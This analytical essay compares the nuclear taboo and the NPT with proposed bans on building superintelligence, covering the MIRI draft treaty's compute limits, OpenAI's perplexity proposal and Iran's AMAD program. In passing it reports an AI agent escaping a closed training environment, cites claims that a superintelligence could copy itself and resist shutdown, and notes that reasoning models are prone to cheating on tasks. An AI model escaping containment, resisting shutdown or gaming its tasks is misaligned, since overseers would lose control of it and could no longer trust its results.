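# The nuclear nonproliferation norm as a model for a norm against superintelligence bids

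## Two nuclear norms and the proposed norm against superintelligence

Two international norms, or shared standards of right and wrong conduct, restrain how states deal with nuclear weapons. The nuclear taboo is the norm against using them in war. The nonproliferation norm is that states without nuclear weapons should not acquire them. Its main legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Since late 2025, campaigners, researchers and a few legislators have argued for a comparable norm that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

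People who argue for a norm against superintelligence bids often cite nuclear weapons as a case where states held back from a dangerous technology. It matters whether they mean holding back from using the weapons or from acquiring them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but nine states have nuclear weapons today, and the NPT recognises only five of them as nuclear-weapon states.

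Some writers conflate the two norms. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, applies the phrase "the nuclear taboo" to the stigma on governments that consider operating outside the NPT, which is a stigma on acquiring the bomb rather than using it. The mistake is easy to make, but anyone who uses the unbroken record of nuclear non-use to predict how well a ban on *building* something would work will be too optimistic.

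### The taboo on use and the norm against acquisition

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. By this she means the belief that first use is wrong, not just the fact of non-use. Senior American officials in the 1950s did not expect such a belief to take hold. Admiral Arthur Radford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. By Tannenwald's account, a grassroots antinuclear movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb did much to establish the taboo, despite long resistance from the US government.

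The taboo has never had much legal support. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons "generally" unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has banned their use since 2021, but only for its members, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. So the states able to break the taboo are still restrained mostly by belief, reputation and fear of the consequences.

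The taboo against using nuclear weapons restrains states that have them, since nobody else can use them, while the nonproliferation norm restrains states that don't. Once a state builds a bomb, the taboo applies to it instead of the nonproliferation norm.

The norms also differ in how quickly anyone would notice a breach. Tannenwald describes the taboo as a "bright line" norm: a state either has used a nuclear weapon or has not, and any use immediately changes the world for everyone. Acquisition is slower and far easier to hide. A government can spend years enriching uranium and working on designs before it has anything that outsiders would call a bomb. Outsiders may learn of the work from inspectors, spies or a test explosion. Sometimes they never get official confirmation. Israel, for example, has not confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

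The two norms also differ in how often they have been broken. No country has broken the nuclear taboo, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki came before the taboo existed. The number of breaches of the nonproliferation norm depends on what one counts. Only North Korea joined the NPT and went on to build a bomb. The count rises to four if it includes India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined and so broke no treaty promise. It rises to at least seven if it also includes South Africa, which built a small arsenal and dismantled it before joining, and Iraq and Libya, which ran secret weapons programs as members but never got a bomb.

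### The NPT in outline

The NPT has two classes of member. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. With 191 parties the treaty covers nearly the whole world, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Six of its articles carry most of the weight:

- **Article I.** Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states get them.
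- **Article II.** Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.
- **Article III.** Non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.
- **Article IV.** All members keep the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect Articles I and II.
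- **Article VI.** All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.
- **Article X.** A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

The IAEA is older than the treaty and separate from it. Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, under which inspectors audit declared material and look for signs of undeclared material. The inspectors have no power to punish. When the agency's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what happens next.

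### Superintelligence bids and the proposals to forbid them

A superintelligence bid is a deliberate attempt by a state or company to build superintelligence, alone or ahead of rivals. Improving a translation program does not count as a bid. Bids are already under way by this definition, because some companies have announced superintelligence as their goal and are racing competitors to build it.

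The shortest proposal to forbid superintelligence bids is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only if the public strongly supported the project. The early signatories were an unusual mix that included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has since drawn more than 70,000 signatures. The signatories did not specify which activities the prohibition would cover or who would enforce it.

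A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers regard superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, published a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence", and stops anyone within its borders from doing so. Parties must also refrain from activities that "materially advance" towards it, a phrase the paper ties to limits on computing power. The halt would last until the dangers have passed, possibly for decades.

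The MIRI team modelled their preamble on the NPT's but made the central promise stricter. Article I of the NPT bars nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. A party to the MIRI agreement would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop states outside the agreement from developing superintelligence. The team argues that this is necessary because even one success by anyone would be too many. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

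Legislators in the United States and Britain took up the idea of a ban in 2026, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in both countries that September. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

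Sanders and Casar's bill would also ban "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans, and have the State Department seek international agreements, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. That same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which comes close to declaring that the United States is making a bid.

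A surprising proposal for limiting superintelligence came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2023 its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might not even work. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Under their proposal, labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future.

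This falls short of a prohibition, since Altman and Brockman still consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and their limits would loosen as safety methods improve. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

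That seems a little harsh, since critics can hold the company to a public promise. But no one has set a limit, so the company cannot break one. The OpenAI proposal is probably closer to the ceilings on missiles and warheads that Washington and Moscow negotiated than to either of the two nuclear norms. Those ceilings let both sides keep building up to an agreed level.

For now, a norm against superintelligence bids is only a proposal. Tannenwald looks for evidence of the nuclear taboo in how people talk, in institutions and in behaviour. For superintelligence, the talk exists and is growing every month, but no institution enforces a ban, and most behaviour is evidence against a norm. The one partial exception is OpenAI, which says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause came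 "at a real competitive cost".

### What a nuclear analogy can and cannot supply

Many critics think nuclear history is the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is software with uses across the economy. Private companies build most of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) accepts these differences and examines what researchers have still gained from the comparison.

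She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or AI governance, draw explicitly on a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. Further titles came from the reference lists of works she had already chosen. The total was 43, and she sorted them by the problem they address:

- the early years of a transformative technology, such as the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control;
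- international security and strategy, including adaptations of nuclear deterrence to AI;
- international institutions and agreements, where the recurring idea is an "IAEA for AI";
- domestic safety regulation, with nuclear power plants as the usual model.

Her central finding is that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers a developed vocabulary for strategic competition. It also widens the range of policies that people will discuss, since governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body. Finally, it provides warnings, because researchers can learn from working out why a safeguard that works for uranium would fail for software.

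The finding is plausible, but Hatz's selection rules favour it. A writer who thought the comparison worthless would be unlikely to draw recommendations from a nuclear case, so most writers in the sample had already decided the comparison was worth making. She also passes on a warning from the historians in her sample that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can test which policies made the difference. A nuclear precedent can therefore show that an arrangement is possible, or expose a problem that a similar arrangement for AI would have to solve, but it can't show that the arrangement would work again.

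### Why a ban on development looks more like nonproliferation

Building a nuclear weapon and using it are separate decisions, often made decades apart, and the taboo applies to use. With superintelligence, the two might not be separate. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, former British Defence Secretary Des Browne points out that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He expects a superintelligent system to be capable of all three. If he is right, the harm could begin once the system is running, without any leader deciding to use it, and a norm against use would come too late. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system.

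Which norm is better depends largely on whether people could control a superintelligence. Someone who expects it to obey its owner might well prefer rules about how the owner may use it. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) favour roughly that kind of rule for AI in general. They argue that AI development is too widespread to lock down but that governments can still restrain behaviour, as when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, though neither could stop the other from acquiring the means.

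This argument is persuasive for something like AI-written propaganda, because the capability is already widespread and the misuse is a separate act. It is much less persuasive for superintelligence, even a fully controllable one, because the first owner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. No rival could then punish a broken promise.

A ban on development would also work like the NPT, in that inspectors would have something physical to look for. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier AI requires large numbers of advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero accept this parallel but point out a limit. A state can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The NPT's drafters could build on a rough distinction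 between peaceful and military work, which is less clear for AI.

In other respects the taboo is the better model. The NPT had to accommodate five states that already had the bomb. Nobody has superintelligence, so every state would start in the position of a non-nuclear-weapon state, and none would need an exemption. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT contains an existing threat, while their agreement would prevent one from arising, and they cite the protocol banning blinding laser weapons as a precedent. Their draft does privilege the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council, but neither would be allowed to build superintelligence. The taboo likewise applies to the United States as much as to North Korea.

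The politics so far also resemble the taboo's early years, with scientists and petitioners pressing governments that would rather keep their options open. By contrast, according to one interpretation Hatz reports, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from spreading. Washington and Beijing have not reached a comparable understanding about AI.

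Campaigners would most like to borrow the taboo's bright line. The taboo covers every nuclear weapon, including ones smaller than the largest conventional bombs. Tannenwald stresses that people had to create this line, and they then had to defend it each time engineers developed a smaller, more usable warhead. "No superintelligence" has some of the same simplicity as a slogan, but it is harder to apply as a rule, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while a training run that goes one step too far may look like the one before it. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so they would forbid the approach to superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. That puts the line somewhere partway through development, as the NPT's drafters did with the word "manufacture", which they left undefined.

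## What counts as acquiring a bomb, and what would count as a bid

A non-nuclear-weapon state that bought a finished bomb would obviously break its Article II promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" one. Manufacture is harder to define, because a weapons program goes through years of research, fuel production, design and testing before anyone assembles a device, and the drafters never specified which of these stages counts as manufacture. They also didn't define the "peaceful purposes" that Article IV protects, as Jonas and Braunstein point out in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?* (2018).

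Anyone drafting a norm against superintelligence bids would face the same problem. "A deliberate attempt to build superintelligence" is clear enough in conversation, but an official would eventually have to decide whether a particular company running particular chips was making one.

### The Foster criteria

While the NPT was being negotiated, other delegations asked the Americans what "manufacture" meant. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the American answer to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1968, days after the treaty opened for signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reprints his statement.

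Foster declined to define "manufacture" because the United States thought it impossible "to formulate a comprehensive definition or interpretation" that would suit every case people might imagine. He instead offered a test of purpose, under which facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". His two examples of prohibited manufacture were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components that "could only have relevance" to such a device.

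Foster then listed activities that the United States would not consider violations in themselves. As long as safeguards applied, a state with a peaceful program could enrich uranium, stockpile fissile material, develop reactors that run on plutonium and study the properties of plutonium metal. He added that safeguards would not settle whether an activity was legal but would help allay suspicion.

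This is a generous list, since getting enough enriched uranium or plutonium is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. It fits Secretary of State Dean Rusk's description of the NPT at the time, which the Washington Examiner's *Can the NPT survive the US war on Iran?* quotes: "The treaty deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted."

In *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), the physicist James Acton cites the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat as finding that nobody had challenged Foster's criteria. Acton himself objects that they rest on peaceful intent, which he thinks is impossible to determine in practice.

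### A finished device or an intention

Some lawyers draw the line near the end of the bomb-making process. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, finds widespread though not universal support for reading "manufacture" as physically making a complete device or, at most, its key parts. One of his arguments is that the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbid states to "develop" the weapons, which also covers research and design, while the NPT's drafters used only "manufacture".

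Evans also notes that the American delegation rejected a Soviet proposal for a further ban on "preparing to manufacture" nuclear weapons. He concludes that a member of the NPT may arguably do some early research and design work on a bomb without breaking Article II.

Others put the line wherever a state starts working towards a bomb on purpose. Christopher Ford, who had worked on treaty compliance in George W. Bush's State Department, defends this reading. A state could otherwise build everything it needed for a weapon out of dual-use technology, legally, while inspectors watched. Ford (2010), in *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*, praises a 2005 US government report that listed five warning signs of a weapons purpose:

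- nuclear facilities that the state has not declared;
- suspicious buying, for example through front companies or with false paperwork;
- more security than a civilian plant needs;
- safeguards violations that look deliberate;
- a program that makes little sense for peaceful purposes and a lot of sense for weapons.

Ford accepts that this leaves a judgment call, because inspectors will rarely find what he calls a "Let's build The Bomb!" memorandum.

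Oddly, both sides cite Foster, who asked whether the facts indicate that an activity's purpose was to acquire a bomb. Evans, following the legal scholar Daniel Joyner, asks whether its purpose "could reasonably be none other than" a contribution to one. Under this small change in wording, almost any believable civilian explanation clears a state.

The negotiating history doesn't settle the matter either. In a note in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026), Mark Goodman, a retired State Department official, argues that American statements from the period are authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the negotiations and drafted the text. But joint authorship would give weight to Soviet views as well as to Foster's words, and the Soviet government seems to have thought that "manufacture" alone did not cover preparation.

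Some Western experts apparently worried about the same gap decades later. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) described experts and negotiators who regretted the loss of the Soviet wording. They wanted Iran to promise not to do "nuclear weapons science" and hoped to extend that promise to every non-nuclear-weapon state, which suggests they didn't think existing rules already banned such work.

### Iran's AMAD Plan

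Iran was the test case. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) traces weapons-related work there to the late 1980s. By the early 2000s, according to the agency's information, the work centred on projects under the AMAD Plan, which Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led. The work stopped in late 2003, and staff cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of what they had been doing.

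The agency sorted its questions into 12 areas, including management, procurement, explosives, components, computer modelling, the search for uranium, preparations for a nuclear test and the fitting of a warhead to a missile. Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed as part of any weapons program, though it confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organisations involved.

Iran had innocent explanations for several items, and the inspectors' efforts to check them show why Acton is so pessimistic about proving intent. Iran claimed it had developed certain detonators to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. The first list of accidents it supplied didn't match the dates of the work. But the agency acknowledged that civilian and conventional military use of such detonators was growing.

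Iran said that a suspect building at its Parchin military complex was used to store chemicals. Samples and satellite images did not support this, but Iran had been refurbishing and landscaping the site since early 2012, and the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not get inside until September 2015. The equipment that inspectors wanted to see was not there by then, and may never have been.

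The agency concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Some uncoordinated work continued afterwards, including computer modelling between 2005 and 2009. Presenting the report to the IAEA board, Director General Yukiya Amano said the activities "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some relevant technical skills. He also reported no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to the work.

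That description is mild for a program that had looked into putting a warhead on a missile. In a 2007 estimate quoted by the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence agencies judged more bluntly that until the autumn of 2003, Iranian military entities "were working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons". The two descriptions are compatible, since Iran could have been trying to build a bomb without getting very far.

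In early 2018 Israeli agents removed a large archive of Iranian documents from a warehouse in Tehran. On 30 April Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of them on television and said they recorded AMAD's goal as five ten-kiloton warheads for missiles. If the documents are genuine, this record is about as close to Ford's imaginary memorandum as anyone could expect to find. Netanyahu's claim concerns AMAD's purpose more than its progress.

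A spokesperson for the IAEA (2018) restated the 2015 findings the next day and added that the agency does not discuss such information in public. Iran has continued to dispute evidence from Israel, and in a 2024 letter it complained that the agency's assessments relied on "unauthentic documents" that Israel had provided.

### Which promise Iran broke

In 2005 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to report nuclear material, experiments and facilities. It found Iran in breach again in June 2025, when Iran still had not explained uranium traces at two undeclared sites. The Congressional Research Service says Iran's failures apparently violated Article III of the NPT, which requires safeguards.

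Opinions differ on whether Iran also broke Article II, and the American position has changed over time. In a 2005 report, the State Department concluded that Iran was pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons and had sought and received help with it, which Article II separately forbids. The 2010 edition called the underlying issues "unresolved". Ford angrily accused the Obama administration of cutting the standards for judging Article II compliance so that it would not have to apply them to Iran. He counted 162 words on those standards in the 2010 edition, compared with 639 in 2005. By 2016, after Iran had reached a nuclear agreement with the major powers, the department considered the earlier issues "resolved".

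Goodman still describes Iran's undeclared program as a breach of Article II, because the United States concluded that Iran meant it to produce weapons. Evans thinks Iran probably never breached Article II, because it never built a device. The Congressional Research Service calls the question unclear. It notes that the NPT has no procedure for deciding whether a member has broken it, and that the UN Security Council has never declared Iran in violation.

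On Foster's original wording, AMAD was probably a breach, because it is hard to think of a peaceful reason to do all of those things in one program, even if each has an innocent use on its own. But Ford himself observed in 2010 that the United States had been essentially alone in accusing Iran of violating Article II. The Security Council acted on the safeguards findings and never had to rule on Iran's purpose. That left undecided whether Iran had broken the NPT's central promise, and enforcement relied instead on the rule about declaring material and facilities, which inspectors could check.

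### Why purpose is a poor test for AI

The five warning signs from 2005 work badly for AI companies. No company has to declare its data centres to an international inspectorate, so no data centre can count as undeclared. Companies normally keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. People worried about AI want heavy security because it makes powerful models harder to steal.

The last sign, a program that makes sense only for weapons, is the most useful one in the nuclear case but the least useful for identifying a superintelligence bid. A very large training run nearly always makes commercial sense, since customers pay for better models. The same run could produce next year's coding assistant and bring the company closer to superintelligence, and the company's managers may sincerely intend both.

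Purpose is unusually easy to prove for now, because some companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. As soon as a rule depended on those statements, the companies would stop making them and describe the same work as product development. A regulator would then have to work out what executives privately hoped to achieve.

Developers might also create superintelligence unintentionally, whereas nobody assembles a nuclear weapon by accident. A model's abilities emerge from automated training instead of being written line by line, and Scher and colleagues stress that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous ones will appear. A lab that wanted only a better research assistant could end up with a system able to do AI research by itself, which might then speed up the work on its successors. Experts disagree about how likely this is. But the word "bid" implies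 intent, and a ban limited to deliberate attempts wouldn't cover this case.

### Limits on compute and research

MIRI's answer is to regulate what goes into an AI system. The fullest version of its rules is in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft sorts training runs by compute, counted in FLOP:

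- **Above 10^24 FLOP:** prohibited.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP:** allowed, but the government must report the run in advance and supply the training code. A new international agency may monitor the run and order a pause. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead.
- **Below 10^22 FLOP:** no oversight.
- **Further training of an existing model:** prohibited above 10^23 FLOP. This includes all training of models that people built before the treaty.

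A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word or word fragment of training text. By that rule, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion words or word fragments.

The developer's purpose still matters in MIRI's draft, but under one clause, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Nobody then has to argue about what the developer intended. Foster leaned the other way, treating safeguards as a reason to give a state the benefit of the doubt.

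The rule would also cover many harmless projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are openly available models from 2025, well behind today's best and nowhere near superintelligence. People could keep using them, but training another model on that scale would require an exemption, which the treaty's governing council could grant by a two-thirds vote, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars. The team set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins, which is also why it would forbid the approach to superintelligence.

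A fixed limit also gets weaker over time, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 100 in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). A run of 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor, would then match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves today, and a run at the legal maximum would match what now takes a hundred times the limit.

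Progress sometimes jumps well ahead of the average rate. By one estimate the team cites, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The agency could keep lowering its thresholds in response, but they would eventually cover consumer computers. The team doubts that anyone could monitor those computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

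This is why the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work on better methods for making frontier models, training across scattered sites or on consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, advances in chip manufacturing, and better AI chip designs. The agency would classify each project as either banned or controlled, and controlled projects could continue under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

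MIRI is asking for much more than the Soviet delegation did in the 1960s. Under Foster's list, NPT members could study plutonium metal under safeguards, whereas under MIRI's draft a university lecturer could break the law by teaching a more efficient way to train a model. The draft's central promise also uses the verb "develop", which on Evans's account already covers research and design.

Restrictions this broad would surely fail at times, but they could still help. If they halved the pace of progress, so that the compute required fell threefold every two years instead of every year, the hundredfold margin would last more than eight years. They would offer less protection against another sudden advance like the transformer, which a small group might find with little warning.

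### Measured capability and the perplexity dispute

A rule could instead be based on what a finished system can do. Sanders and Casar's bill and the MIRI draft both define superintelligence this way, though the MIRI draft doesn't use its definition to determine when to stop. Both definitions mention the ability to destroy humanity, which no one can safely test, so a capability rule needs to measure something safer to test that increases with the danger.

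OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment in a text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the ones that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

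The measure is attractive because it gives a single number and no model can get a perfect score on it, as models can on an exam. Prediction also tends to improve smoothly as compute grows, so a lab can roughly forecast the score before a large run begins. Most capability tests, by contrast, can't identify a dangerous model until someone has trained it.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards for success).

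Kaplan's company would be subject to any such limit, so it has an interest in the answer, but his objections still look right. Reinforcement learning can make a model a far better programmer without making it any better at predicting text. A lab that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable without changing their official perplexity score. Relying on reinforcement learning could also have bad side effects. Scher and colleagues note that reasoning models, which labs train largely this way, are especially prone to cheating on their tasks.

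Perplexity is also hard to use as a limit on how smart AI becomes "relative to people". Language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still poor at most other things. No perplexity score obviously corresponds to human ability, so negotiators would have little to guide them in choosing a limit.

### AMAD and a training run under each definition

Iran's AMAD program would probably have counted as a violation under a definition based on purpose, but too late to matter, because the work stopped in 2003 and outsiders spent the next 15 years assembling the evidence of what it was for. It would not have counted under a definition based on capability, because Iran never had a device that could explode.

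A definition based on inputs would have nearly missed Iran's AMAD plan, because counting uranium reveals little about work on the other parts of a bomb. The IAEA assessed that any nuclear material available to the plan was too little to distinguish from ordinary measurement error. Iran got into trouble because of other things it had failed to declare, including uranium imports and enrichment experiments.

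Suppose two companies each start a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit. One has announced that it is building superintelligence, and the other wants to sell software to accountants. A test based on purpose would count only the first as making a bid, although the two models may turn out much the same. A test based on capability couldn't be applied until training was well advanced. Even then, neither run would probably count as a bid, since no model so far has, and the first one that did might be identified too late for anyone to act. A test based on inputs would put both companies in breach once they passed 10^24 FLOP, and an inspector could establish that while there was still time to stop them.

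For AI, then, limits on inputs seem best, even though they would ban the accountants' software along with the bid. Purpose could still help a court decide how harshly to punish a violation, and capability tests could identify a model that turned out more dangerous than its compute suggested. But a compute limit can't catch AI's version of AMAD, a small team that uses few chips and works out how to build superintelligence with far fewer than anyone thought necessary. Only the MIRI draft's research limits would cover that team, and the NPT offers less precedent for them than for any other part of the draft.

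## Whom the norm binds and what they receive for complying

A definition of a bid is useful only if governments agree to be bound by it. The NPT lets only five states keep the bomb, yet nearly every other state accepted it.

The NPT is usually explained as an exchange. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, members get help with civilian nuclear energy (Article IV), a promise of disarmament talks (Article VI), and some assurance that their neighbours aren't building bombs. Some also have a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, but that protection comes from alliances such as NATO, not from the NPT.

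### What members without the bomb received

The nuclear-weapon states' first drafts of the NPT dealt only with nonproliferation. Negotiators added Article IV, on peaceful use, and Article VI, on disarmament, once other states joined the talks. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner concludes that the treaty is a contract in which nonproliferation, peaceful use and disarmament count equally, and that the nuclear-weapon states have not met their obligations under it.

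Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation to the treaty's 2000 review conference, disputes this in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, his Arms Control Today review of Joyner's book. He points out that Articles I and II are flat prohibitions, while members merely "undertake to facilitate" nuclear trade under Article IV and "pursue negotiations" under Article VI. Exporters have always attached conditions to nuclear trade. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. It later waived that rule for India, giving a state that had refused to join the NPT one of the treaty's main benefits.

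Wulf thinks NPT members mainly wanted security from each other, and calls disarmament and the peaceful use of nuclear energy "icing on the cake". A neighbour's binding pledge, checked by inspectors, is valuable even to a state with no interest in a bomb. Before the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, Indonesia proposed renewing it for 25 years at a time. The best argument for permanence that Wulf heard came from a West African official, who wasn't worried about his country's neighbours at the time but couldn't say what they would want in 25 years.

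Wulf is defending a policy he used to run, and he may understate the importance of the disarmament promise, which he admits diplomats from these states stressed in Geneva and New York. But his account, unlike Joyner's, explains why so few members have left while the five arsenals remain. Kaplow (2014) offers some statistical support. He argues that where states need reciprocity, a regime's track record affects whether they comply, and he finds strong evidence of this in data on nonproliferation violations. A new norm for AI would have no track record to reassure states that others will comply.

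Allies that offered protection often applied pressure too. Bell and colleagues (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programs.

### The cartel interpretation

On a more cynical view, the strongest states got the bomb first and then barred others from getting it. They gave up little by promising not to transfer nuclear weapons, and Article VI of the Nonproliferation Treaty set no date for giving up their own.

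Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the cartel and the exchange in one game-theoretic model. Most states prefer a world with few nuclear-armed states and will forgo the bomb if they expect others to. A few want it regardless, and if they succeed, the other states have less reason to hold back. A superpower can coerce those few, but this takes substantial resources, and its rival might exploit the effort by helping its own friends get the bomb. The two superpowers therefore have to collude by both pressuring would-be nuclear states and refusing to support them. They have the resources to do this only because most states comply voluntarily.

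By this account, the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but didn't, because each still saw advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. They changed their minds after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became much more difficult allies. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states.

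In *Article Review Forum 68* (introduced by Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this explanation of the timing. He points instead to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other, and argues that Moscow cared far more about West Germany than about China. He cites a Soviet diplomat who thought a West German bomb would raise the danger of a third world war, but an Indian one would cause no serious tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow refrained from criticising it.

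American enforcement was inconsistent too. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said of Washington's objections to Pakistan's nuclear program that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Cases like these show that the superpowers enforced the norm when they had no more urgent priorities, though they don't refute the model.

### Binding the strongest states

A norm against superintelligence bids would exempt nobody, and under the MIRI draft the United States and China would bind themselves first. That is fairer than the NPT, but it removes the incentive that made the superpowers willing to enforce the NPT, which was to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons while the superpowers themselves kept theirs. With AI, the two natural enforcers are also the two states most likely to host a successful bid, so each would have to restrain its own developers and trust the other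 to do the same.

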